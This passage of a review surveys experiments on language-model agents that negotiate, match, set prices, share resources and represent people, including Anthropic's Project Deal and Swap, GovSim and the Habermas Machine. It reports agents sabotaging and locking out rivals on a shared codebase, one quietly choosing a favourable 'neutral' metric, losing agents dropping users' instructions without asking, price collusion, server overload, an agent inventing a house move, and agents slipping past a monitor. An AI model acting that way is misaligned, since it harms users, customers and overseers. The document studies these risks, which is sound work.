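The experiment did not test dishonest bargaining. The agents had instructions to open with their true ideal settings and a warning that an agent would not be considered in future if the talks failed. Under the fixed procedure, an agent that exaggerated its first demand would pull the first compromise towards itself and then earn extra weight by backing down. A utility that owned both programs would not need to negotiate, since it could calculate the best trade-offs directly, as Poudel and colleagues did to check their results. Negotiation is more useful when the programs have different owners who want to keep their goals private, but those owners also have more reason to exaggerate.

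### Rules that reward honesty

Another approach is to choose a rule under which lying doesn't help. Hoshino and colleagues tested rules for matching, in which people get jobs or school places without bidding. In each simulated market, five agents applied for places offered by five others. The agents used GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Under deferred acceptance, applicants submit a ranking of employers, and a program sends each application to the applicant's first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest. The program then sends the rejected applications to their next choices, and no match is final until the rejections stop. Suppose Ana prefers the hospital to the school. If the hospital rejects her, she can still take the school's place from anybody the school likes less, so she loses nothing by ranking the hospital first. Under the Boston mechanism,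 employers make final decisions in every round. The school may have filled its place by the time the hospital rejects Ana, so she may do better by pretending that the school is her first choice.

Deferred acceptance always produces a stable result if applicants are honest. A result is stable if no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. When language-model agents used deferred acceptance, at least 86% of results were stable in every setting. When the agents negotiated freely with randomly chosen partners, at most 60% were stable. Free negotiation worked better if applicants could choose whom to talk to, and in three settings at least 99% of its results were stable.

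The agents were more honest than people under two rules, deferred acceptance and a modified version that gives applicants better matches but sometimes lets them gain by lying. In the human experiment that Hoshino and colleagues used for comparison, 45% to 55% of participants were honest under standard deferred acceptance and 65% to 70% under the modified version.

Even so, the agents' honesty did not always match the theory. Applicants also have no reason to lie under top trading cycles, a rule that in effect lets them trade their priorities at different employers with each other. Yet agents were not always more honest under this rule than under the modified version of deferred acceptance. If all applicants rank honestly under top trading cycles, the result is always efficient, meaning that no applicant could do better without another doing worse. In some settings, fewer than half of the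 results were efficient, so at least one agent must have lied about its ranking in more than half of the runs. A proof that honesty is the best policy is therefore not enough to predict what a given model will do.

Hoshino and colleagues made the test demanding by showing every agent all the others' preferences, which makes it easier to find a profitable lie. But they also gave each agent its own preferences as a finished list, which made the test easier in that respect.

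### Does a persona represent anyone?

Real stakeholders seldom list all their preferences or provide a table of scores. Many researchers instead give an agent a persona, a short description of a stakeholder's role and concerns, and treat its answers as a guide to what the stakeholder would say. In trials with real people, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, researchers can check an agent against the person it serves, but most simulations have no such check.

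In *Finding Common Ground*, Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) simulated decision conferences, which are meetings where a neutral facilitator helps people with different views work towards a recommendation. They concluded that adding an agent to detect agreement made the outcomes comparable to those of real conferences. However, much of their testing was about whether models can recognise a speaker's position, and they used a language model to judge the simulated debates. A model can be good at recognising agreement among simulated participants even if real participants would have agreed on something else.

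*Who Speaks for the Water?* (Lillo-Saavedra, Salgado-Vargas and colleagues, 2026) simulated a dispute over a proposed reservoir on Chile's Longaví River. Its personas were based on unusually detailed fieldwork: interviews, a survey of 293 water users, and 456 press articles and official documents. Just over 100 agents, all using the small model Qwen3-8B, represented small farmers, larger producers, a forestry company and public bodies. Each month, pairs of agents exchanged arguments, and a separate evaluator judged whether the listener had changed its position.

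The researchers ran four scenarios, varying how often the agents talked and whether the river's management board and an environmental group were included. Support for the reservoir started at about 41% and fell to zero within 7 to 14 months in all four. Even the forestry company's agent, whose persona favoured the reservoir, ended up opposed.

Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues attribute this mainly to distrust of water institutions, which made arguments for the reservoir harder to sustain. The survey did find distrust, with 84% of respondents saying the state water-works agency was absent from the area. But 78% also said taking part in the management board brought benefits, so local views were more mixed than the simulated ones. The researchers acknowledge that the model may be biased towards opposition, because its training text probably contains a lot of criticism of large infrastructure projects.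 They have not yet compared the simulation with observed opinion or repeated it with another model, so we can't tell whether the simulated opposition reflects the farmers' distrust or the model's bias.

Some of the more specific findings are also weak. Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues designed the state agency's agent to collect other agents' arguments, without the ability to persuade. When it almost never persuaded anybody, they presented this as a sign of its lack of legitimacy. The environmental group's success rate of 67% in one scenario came from only three conversations.

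Agents with different personas can also lose their differences when they talk. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, assigned three agents to patient intake, medical care and scheduling in an outpatient clinic. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, staff idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. The initial ratings differed between roles and varied with conditions in the clinic. The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds of discussion, which sometimes erased or reversed the differences between roles.

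For comparison, the researchers used a formula that moved every rating 35% of the way to the group's average in each round. If the three agents rate waiting time at 9, 5 and 4, the average is 6, and after three rounds the ratings are about 6.8, 5.7 and 5.5. They are much closer together, but the intake agent's rating is still the highest. A discussion that ends with three identical ratings may look like a successful compromise even though the agents have stopped representing different people.

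Boresta and colleagues also had agents acting as a patient, a doctor or a manager choose between pairs of plans for an emergency department. The choices depended largely on which plan came first. Knowing the plans' waiting times and opening hours helped to predict the choice better than the order alone for only two of the six combinations of model and role. These were small models running on local computers, and larger ones may do better. Asking each question again with the options reversed is an easy way to check whether they do.

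*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 764 people with 800 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B with cautious, neutral or bold personas. In the game, players choose one of nine numbered locations, where higher numbers offer larger rewards but a greater risk of attack by a predator. They play first alone and then in pairs. Each pair goes to the midpoint of its two choices and shares the result.

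Cautious and bold partners moved towards each other in both groups, so the average results looked similar, but the round-by-round choices differed. People adjusted more when they were further from their partner and responded when the partner had just moved towards them. Agents reacted only about a fifth as strongly to the distance and showed no detectable response to the partner's last move. A person who makes a concession to encourage one in return might therefore get nothing back from such an agent.

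In human pairs, the bold partner gave up more, while in pairs of agents the cautious one did. The study tested only one model, and its players differed in their attitude to risk rather than in their interests. If the pattern also holds in negotiations, a cautious principal could concede more by sending an agent than by bargaining in person, even though the average compromise is similar to that between humans.

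## Experiments: conflict, collusion and overuse of shared resources

In negotiation experiments, the agents know that the other parties exist and have a procedure for reaching a deal. Agents that work on the same software, sell in the same market or use the same server often have no such procedure and don't know about one another. They may find out only when their actions conflict.

### Three instructions for one codebase

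Anthropic tested what happens when three users unknowingly give agents incompatible instructions. Three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine, had to translate a Python program on a fourth machine into another language. Each had a different target language, so only one could fully succeed, and none knew at first about the others. The researchers had seen similar behaviour in real use. They ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

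With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They shut down one another's programs, disabled accounts and disguised their own code. The episodes ended in four ways:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Withdrawal:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **No settlement:** they were still fighting when time ran out.

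With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In the successful episodes, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. They removed their harmful code, sometimes left written apologies, and asked a human to step in.

The 98% figure measures only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out and only later restored their access and agreed to a truce. On a live system, the lockout could have done damage by then. Anthropic concludes that willingness to cooperate does not simply rise with ability, since a more capable agent can also use force sooner. The three agents in each episode were copies of one model, which may have helped them understand one another.

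### A contest that the losers accepted

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents ended the conflict by comparing the performance of their three versions and letting the winner keep the codebase. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded and dropped their users' instructions.

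This was good coordination in one sense, because it stopped the sabotage and left only one version in control. But the users had asked for a particular language, not for the fastest program. One user might have wanted TypeScript because the company's programmers already knew it, which a speed test doesn't measure. If the test had measured how many programmers could maintain the code, TypeScript might have won.

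The losing agents also gave up their users' whole claim without asking them. If all three users worked for one company, the company might have been happy with the result. If they worked for different companies, two users lost a dispute they didn't know they were in. The agents could have stopped work, kept all three versions and sent the test results to the users. Agents can settle a dispute by contest on their users' behalf only if the users have agreed to its terms, so the agents in these episodes are better seen as having made peace without representing their users.

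### Why sellers might keep prices high

Conflict harms the agents' own principals, but agents can also harm outsiders by colluding. Economists study collusion with Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and the seller with the lowest price gets all the customers, or splits them with any sellers that tie.

Suppose two sellers buy a product wholesale for 10 and customers want 100 units. If both charge 15, each sells 50 units and earns 250. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 sells all 100 and earns 499. The other seller has the same reason to undercut that price, so in a single round the price should fall almost to 10.

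Repeated sales change the calculation. Suppose a price cut leads the rival to sell at cost in every later round. The seller that cut its price earns 499 once and then nothing, while a seller that keeps charging 15 earns 250 every round. If profit in each round counts for *δ* times as much as profit in the round before, keeping the price high is worthwhile when

*250 + 250δ + 250δ² + … = 250/(1 − δ) ≥ 499*

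which means that *δ* must be at least about 0.5. With five sellers, each earns only 100 a round at the high price, and *δ* must be at least 0.8. High prices should therefore be harder to sustain when there are more sellers or when some of them care little about the future.

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in such a market. All had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one pointed out in the first round that wholesale was 10 for all of them and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

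### Wording, information and differences between sellers

The agents' instructions affect how high prices go. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds without being able to talk. One version of the instructions stressed protecting profits, and another mentioned that a lower price can increase sales. Neither suggested colluding, but both led to prices above the competitive level, and prices were much higher with the first version than with the second.

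Fish and colleagues also rewound some runs and added a worry about price wars to an agent's notes. The agent then set higher prices, which is evidence that this worry helps keep prices up. When Garra repeated the main experiment with the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect was weaker. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the instructions about protecting profits and in 29% of runs with the other version of the instructions.

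What the agents can see also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using language models in a market where the cheapest seller takes every sale. Some agents set a price every round after reading the full price history, including rivals' prices. They kept prices so high that customers received only 15% of the total gains from trade. Other agents saw a summary of their own results and revised their pricing strategy every 25 or 50 rounds. Their prices fell close to cost, and customers received 95% of the gains.

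However, hiding rivals' prices isn't a reliable remedy. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could see its rival's prices with one that couldn't. The second agent learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices. The market price averaged about 0.26 towards the end, compared with a competitive level below 0.13 and a maximum allowed price of 0.36.

Real sellers also differ from one another more than the agents in most experiments do. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers one feature at a time, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

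| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and an older type of program that is still learning by trial and error | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
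| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and data weakened collusion, as the theory predicts. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. The effect of adding sellers is less clear. Groups of three agents charged higher prices than pairs, and in a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four agents reached the highest allowed price and stayed there.

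### Attempts to bring prices down

Garra tried three remedies. Adding a warning to the instructions lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding another active seller that set random prices worked best and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for that market.

Expected damages make a high price less profitable. Suppose a seller overcharges customers by 250, has a 20% chance of getting caught and would then have to repay three times the overcharge. Its expected damages are 0.2 × 3 × 250 = 150. Doubling the overcharge would double the expected damages, whereas a fixed fine would stay the same. Someone still has to work out the competitive price, which is much easier in a simulation than in a real market. They also have to decide whether price matching without any agreement breaks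 competition law.

Prices in Garra's version were already closer to the competitive level than in the GPT-4 experiment, so the remedies had less room to lower them. The results support changing the sellers' incentives or the market rather than relying on a warning, but they don't show that the same measures would break up stronger collusion.

### Similar agents crowding the same resource

Agents can also get in one another's way without fighting or colluding. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

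Each agent has a reason to send more requests. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second and the system picks at random which to accept, so each agent gets 10% of the accepted requests. If one agent sends 30 requests a second, its share rises to 30/39, or 77%. Once all ten do the same, each is back to 10%, but the system has to handle 30 times as many requests.

Anthropic attributes such failures partly to similarity between agents, which causes the symmetry trap. Agents make the same choices even in open-ended work. Several agents asked to write short fiction on any subject gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have discussed who would build what.

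Similar agents are more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance of making a particular mistake. If they decide independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one makes it, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they always decide alike, there is a 5% chance that all ten make it at once. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a power network that can cope with one failed agent may not cope with ten.

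The job-queue run doesn't prove that the agents' similarity caused the overload, because it wasn't compared with a run using a varied group. Agents built on different models would also gain by sending more requests. Similarity probably made the overload worse by leading the agents to the same tactic at the same time. Using models from several companies may not help if they all respond alike, just as mixing model sizes did not stop Keppo and colleagues' agents from colluding.

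A shared forum might help agents agree on how often to send requests, but only if they are inclined to cooperate. The system's operator could instead limit the number of requests per owner. That would remove the advantage of asking faster, if owners can't register under several names.

### Using up a common resource

Some shared resources recover if people use them sparingly. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language-model agents can manage such a resource. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and can discuss it afterwards. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons.

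If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the agents can catch the same amount every month. If each catches 12 tons, 40 remain, and the stock recovers to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month there are too few fish for each agent to catch 12 tons, and the lake is soon empty. By taking slightly more each month, the agents end up with 160 tons in total, when they could have had 50 a month indefinitely.

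Most of the models available in 2024 used up the shared resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when they could talk, and when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. More recent models can still benefit from this kind of help. For example, Yuan and colleagues' harvesting agents did better when they planned for the whole group.

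Overuse can also waste a resource that doesn't need time to recover. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. Each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the total was above 20, the server reduced every agent's share:

*amount received = request × (20 / total requests)²*

If all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8, the requests total 24, and that agent gets about 5.6 while the others get 2.8 each. If all ask for 8, each gets 2. An agent that cares only about its own share should ask for 8 whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if they all asked for 4.

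The agents overloaded the server. Telling them to prioritize avoiding an overload, rather than their own work, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Telling them after each round how much capacity the group had lost wasn't enough either, because some agents kept their requests high and left the others to cut back. Under this rule, that is the best choice for a selfish agent. A cap of 4 units per agent would have prevented every overload, but it would waste capacity whenever some agents needed less.

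### Fifteen social risks

The server test is one of 15 that Huang and colleagues designed to reproduce problems familiar from human groups. Their main results were:

| Failure | How often it happened | Safeguard or change tried |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers keep prices high | 1 of 5 runs with basic instructions | Advice to think long term: 0 of 5. The same advice with a patient personality: 3 of 5 |
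| Agents form an alliance to use a cheap computer first | 4 of 6 runs | A fee for moving another agent up the queue made alliances shorter |
| Nobody takes on unattractive tasks | 3 of 3 runs with two such tasks | The instructions already warned that the project would fail |
| A better-informed agent misleads its partner | 8 of 8 runs | None |
| The group accepts a false news story | 6 of 10 runs | None |
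| Agents follow a senior colleague's wrong medical advice | 10 of 10 runs | Not mentioning the colleague's experience: 0 of 10 |
| Agents with clashing customs fail to agree on a festival plan | 2 of 3 runs | A mediator: 0 of 3 |
| Traders follow an outdated instruction to the end | 4 of 12 runs | None |
| Agents act on an unclear request without asking | every run | The same model working alone did ask |
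| Agents sneak a secret number past a monitor | 0 of 10 runs | The monitor blocked all mentions of numbers |

The samples are too small for precise rates. If three cases of collusion fell at random among ten runs in two groups of five, all three would land in the same group one time in six, so the gap between 0 of 5 and 3 of 5 could easily be due to chance. The project summary, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025), also gives the rate of collusion with the patient personality as one in three in one place and three in five in another. It lists the models tested as GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which are now old.

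Some of the explanations are doubtful as well. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agent that gave the final verdict on the news story followed a mistaken majority. But in four of the six runs with a wrong verdict, the agents judged the story fake more often than true, so something else must have misled the final agent, perhaps the popularity of the sources that had spread the story.

The alliance over the cheap computer may not have been harmful overall. Three agents each had a six-hour job and then a four-hour job, but only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford. If they took turns in the original order, the three six-hour jobs used 18 hours, and nobody could afford to finish the second job. With an alliance, two agents finished both jobs, though this was unfair to the third, which was left out. The fee, meant as a safeguard, weakened the alliance, but then only one agent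 finished both jobs and the group completed less work.

Huang and colleagues conclude that warnings are often too weak and that designers should build safeguards into the rules. The experiments with the server and the unclaimed tasks support this, as does the medical test, in which agents followed a colleague's bad advice even though the text describing the colleague's experience also said that experts can be wrong. But the mediator, one of the most successful safeguards, was only a change in one agent's instructions. Telling an agent to propose compromises may have worked better than a general warning because it gave the agent something specific to do.

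### Do the experiments provoke these failures?

Critics can object that researchers designed the experiments in ways that made failure likely. In the codebase experiment, the agents had goals they couldn't all achieve and enough access to lock one another out. The server's rule rewarded selfish requests. In the pricing experiments, sellers faced the same few rivals for many rounds, with no new competitors and no customers who might complain. Experiments by Keppo and colleagues support this objection, since collusion weakened when the sellers differed in ways real firms do.

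Many of the conditions in these experiments are ordinary. Online shops can see one another's prices, and their owners want to maximise profit. Two people can easily give agents contradictory instructions about the same software. The researchers also did not ask for the harmful behaviour. Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high although their instructions did not mention collusion, and Anthropic's agents were asked to translate a program and were not asked to attack anyone.

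Competition won't necessarily lead firms to choose the safer designs either. Bichler and colleagues found that agents using summaries of their own results earned 71% to 72% of the profits against several standard pricing programs, mostly by undercutting them. A firm could therefore have good reason to choose that design, but when every seller used it, prices fell close to cost. The firms would then earn more if they all switched to agents that read the full price history, and their customers would pay higher prices.

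The objection applies more strongly to the percentages. A truce rate of 98% or a collusion rate of three in five applies to a particular model, set of instructions and level of access, and could change if any of these did. The experiments are better evidence of which designs raise the risk of a failure than of how often that failure happens in live use.

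## Trials with real people: representation and mediation

Trials with real people can show whether they end up better off when an agent acts for them, and whether they notice when it does the job badly. Only a few such trials exist so far, and the participants usually had little at stake.

### A market for unwanted belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025, in which 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco traded their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. A program then called on the agents at random in a Slack channel, where they could list an item, make an offer or close a deal, but could not consult the people they represented. Everyone had a budget of $100,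 which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had spent and earned.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one version, in which every agent used Opus, led to real exchanges, and participants did not learn which one it was until they had completed a survey.

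In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The average participant took part in about 5.4 deals, since each deal involves two people. The agents bargained in ordinary English, with no set procedure. Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The agents also made some odd mistakes. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up a recent house move to explain its slow reply. This did no harm, but an invented fact about the owner could matter a great deal in an insurance claim or a rental contract.

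### What the stronger model was worth

Chance decided who got which model in the two mixed markets, so Anthropic could compare the results of Opus and Haiku for the same people and the same items:

| Measure | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
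| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth 12% to 13% of that to either the buyer or the seller. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $38 with a Haiku agent and for $65 with an Opus agent.

The price estimates are less reliable than the count of deals because they cover only completed sales. Anthropic notes that they could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. The average prices paid by each type of buyer need even more caution. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, which compares prices for the same items, so part of the gap probably arises because the two groups bought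 different things.

Most of the price advantage came at the other side's expense. If a buyer and a seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects nearly cancel out, and the price rises by only 2.68 − 2.45 = $0.23. Each person still has a reason to pay for the better model, if only to avoid being the one without it. The additional deals might be a real gain for everyone, but Opus agents may also have taken deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The real market, where everybody had Opus, produced fewer deals than the average of the other three (186 compared with 199), so it provides no clear evidence that giving everyone better agents increases trade.

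### Whether people could tell

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Both are almost exactly at the midpoint of 4, but this doesn't prove that each deal seemed fair, since a 1 and a 7 also average 4.

The survey also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, and warns that inequality could grow in real markets without the losers realising.

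The evidence for this is thin. At least 20 of the 28 participants would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. Participants could also see all four results when they ranked them, so somebody who chose the Haiku result may have noticed the worse prices but cared more about getting a particular book than about saving three dollars. Outside an experiment, nobody shows people the deal that a better agent would have made, which is a stronger reason than the survey to expect them to miss a disadvantage.

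The setting was also unusually friendly. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, spent the company's money, and had to meet the colleagues they traded with. Nobody tried to trick the agents, but Anthropic expects that businesses might design offers to attract agents' attention, or hide instructions in messages to make an agent reveal secrets or accept a bad deal.

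A simulation suggests what a tougher opponent could do. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 openly available models that negotiated for simulated owners against a scripted opponent that exploited every mistake. The models got the right outcome without breaching the owner's trust in 6% to 75% of cases. Of the agreements they reached, 48% involved at least one breach, such as revealing the owner's limit or agreeing to terms without permission. An owner who sees only the final price could therefore miss a breach.

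### Telling an agent to be tough

Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to be friendly, while others wanted them to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After allowing for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

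The evidence for this result is weaker than for the comparison between models, because participants chose their own instructions. People who ask for hard bargaining may also own different things or set different limits. Anthropic points out that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that how people prompt their agents affects the results.

Anthropic later ran a more controlled trial, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to swap the book for a better one. Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's guess.

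The agent's ranking of the ten books agreed with the owner's on 61% of pairs (about 27 of 45). Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but random guessing would give 50%. For a random pair of these books, if the agent swapped the one it ranked lower for the one it ranked higher, the owner would have preferred to keep the original about four times in ten.

The agents traded well given what they knew. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners. It also reran the trading dozens of times with other models and instructions, and again the choice of model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. People who already have an agent may therefore gain more from talking with it longer about what they want than from telling it to drive a hard bargain.

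### Making unequal agents matter less

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that trade between agents could worsen existing inequality, and suggest auctions as one way to allocate resources fairly. The rules of a market make a difference. Agents in Project Deal haggled, so the better haggler gained, whereas haggling skill is no use in a VCG auction, where a bidder acting alone does best by bidding honestly. But an auction can't help an agent that misunderstands its owner, which was the main problem in Project Swap, and it still favours people who can afford to bid more.

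Another approach is to let people negotiate and use the agent only for advice. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with more than 200 people. Participants preferred an adviser that left them in control, but they got better results when an agent negotiated for them.

A group can also share one agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday tasks, such as ordering food together, and found that groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. A shared agent has to mediate between users who have different aims.

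### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people can reach agreement by exchanging reasons. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It helps a small group write a joint statement on a disputed question:

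1. **Opinions.** Each member privately writes what they think.
2. **Drafts.** A language model reads all the opinions and writes a number of possible group statements.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second model uses each member's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. **Aggregation.** A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. **Critique.** The members read the winning draft and write down their objections.
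6. **Revision.** The language model writes new drafts that take account of the objections, and the system repeats the ranking and the vote to choose the final statement.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts two at a time. Suppose five residents disagree about removing parking spaces for a bike lane. Draft A supports the plan, draft B would remove the spaces gradually and keep those for disabled drivers, and draft C opposes the plan. The system predicts that two residents would rank the drafts A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. Three residents prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins. If each resident had voted only for their favourite, B would have come last with one vote.

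The result depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the system wrongly predicts that one of the opponents would choose A over B, three residents appear to prefer A to B, and the supporters' draft wins. Members can't lie about a ranking that a model makes for them, but they can influence it by exaggerating their opinions and objections, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite problem moves to an earlier step.

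More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the experiments. When they compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators, they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population.

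The 56% to 44% preference is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than trained professionals. The machine's main advantage may be speed, since it can read and redraft for many small groups at once.

Critics have mostly questioned what the process leaves out. Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, pointed out that the members never explain their feelings to one another, which is how people understand an opponent. She also worried that a minority could be too small to influence the statement but suffer most from the result. In the parking example, one disabled driver among a hundred residents would hardly affect the vote between drafts.

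Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Townhall*, raise a further limitation. The Habermas Machine's participants discussed subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage, which most people already knew something about. When a town has to decide about a new drainage system, few residents have informed opinions to start from.

### A mediator that arrives after the deal

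The Habermas Machine produces a statement that binds nobody, whereas Yang and Nyarko tested a mediator whose proposals can replace a contract. They recruited 344 adults in the US online as the parties to a fictional deal. A geography teacher had bought a web address by mistake, and the owner of a small business wanted it.

The two sides first negotiated by text chat without any help. Of the pairs that reached a deal, half kept it. For the other half, an agent using GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately about its interests. It could see the deal and the chat but not the secret instructions for each role. A second agent then used both interviews to write an improved deal, which replaced the first only if both sides accepted it.

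Settling the price first gives people a reason to be open. Before the price is settled, a buyer who needs the address for a product launch next week will hide the urgency, because the seller could charge more. Afterwards, the seller can't use that information to raise the price without the buyer's consent. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment in which suppliers knew which location a buyer wanted most. When asked before the auction that set the price, 42% recommended it, but 94% of winning suppliers did so afterwards.

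In an invented example, both sides gain without changing the price. A transfer within two days is worth $200 to the buyer and would cost the seller $20 in trouble. A public thank-you on the business's website is worth $50 to the seller and would cost the buyer $10. A deal with both terms leaves the buyer $190 better off and the seller $30 better off. They might not have mentioned either wish while haggling over the price. Public recognition or promotion was the most common subject in the interviews.

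Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. The proposals left the price unchanged in all but two cases and mostly added practical terms, such as when to pay and who would help with the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original deals had included any terms besides the price.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Without the mediator | With the mediator |
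|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the deal | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| Fairness to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| Satisfaction with the negotiation | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| The deal is clear and practical | 6.17 | 6.21 |

Earlier systems of this kind did much worse. In one study, only 21 of the 163 pairs whose deals could be improved went on to improve them. Those systems relied on preferences that people had stated before the negotiation, and the two sides had to start bargaining again to change anything. With the new mediator, they only had to answer questions and then say yes or no.

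Yang and Nyarko treat acceptance as evidence that the new deals made at least one side better off without harming the other. Acceptance shows that people believed this at the time, but nobody had to carry out the sale, so the study can't show whether the extra terms were worth having. Participants could earn a bonus of at most $3. The other pairs had no conversation comparable to the interview, so some of the higher satisfaction may have come from the attention or from the offer of a "win-win" deal, as Yang and Nyarko acknowledge.

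The veto protects people only from proposals they can see are worse than what they have, so they may still accept one with a drawback they overlook. The mediator also can't help pairs that never reach a first deal. Both sides have to tell it their secrets, so they have to trust whoever runs it, and lawyers disagree about whether a company can owe loyalty to both its users and its shareholders.

### Who writes the agent's brief

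Hausladen and colleagues studied agents that advise people before a public vote. They adapted a real plan to add bike lanes, benches and trees to a street in Lausanne, Switzerland, and remove parking spaces. They recruited 200 participants online, mostly in the UK, rather than local residents, and asked them to imagine living in a fictional city with this plan.

Half of the participants read a web page with pictures, and the others watched a narrated 360-degree video with the same facts. Everyone could then talk to two agents. Flo answered factual questions, and Gustavo encouraged people to think about trade-offs and other residents' points of view. Both relied on facts the researchers had compiled from the city's planning documents.

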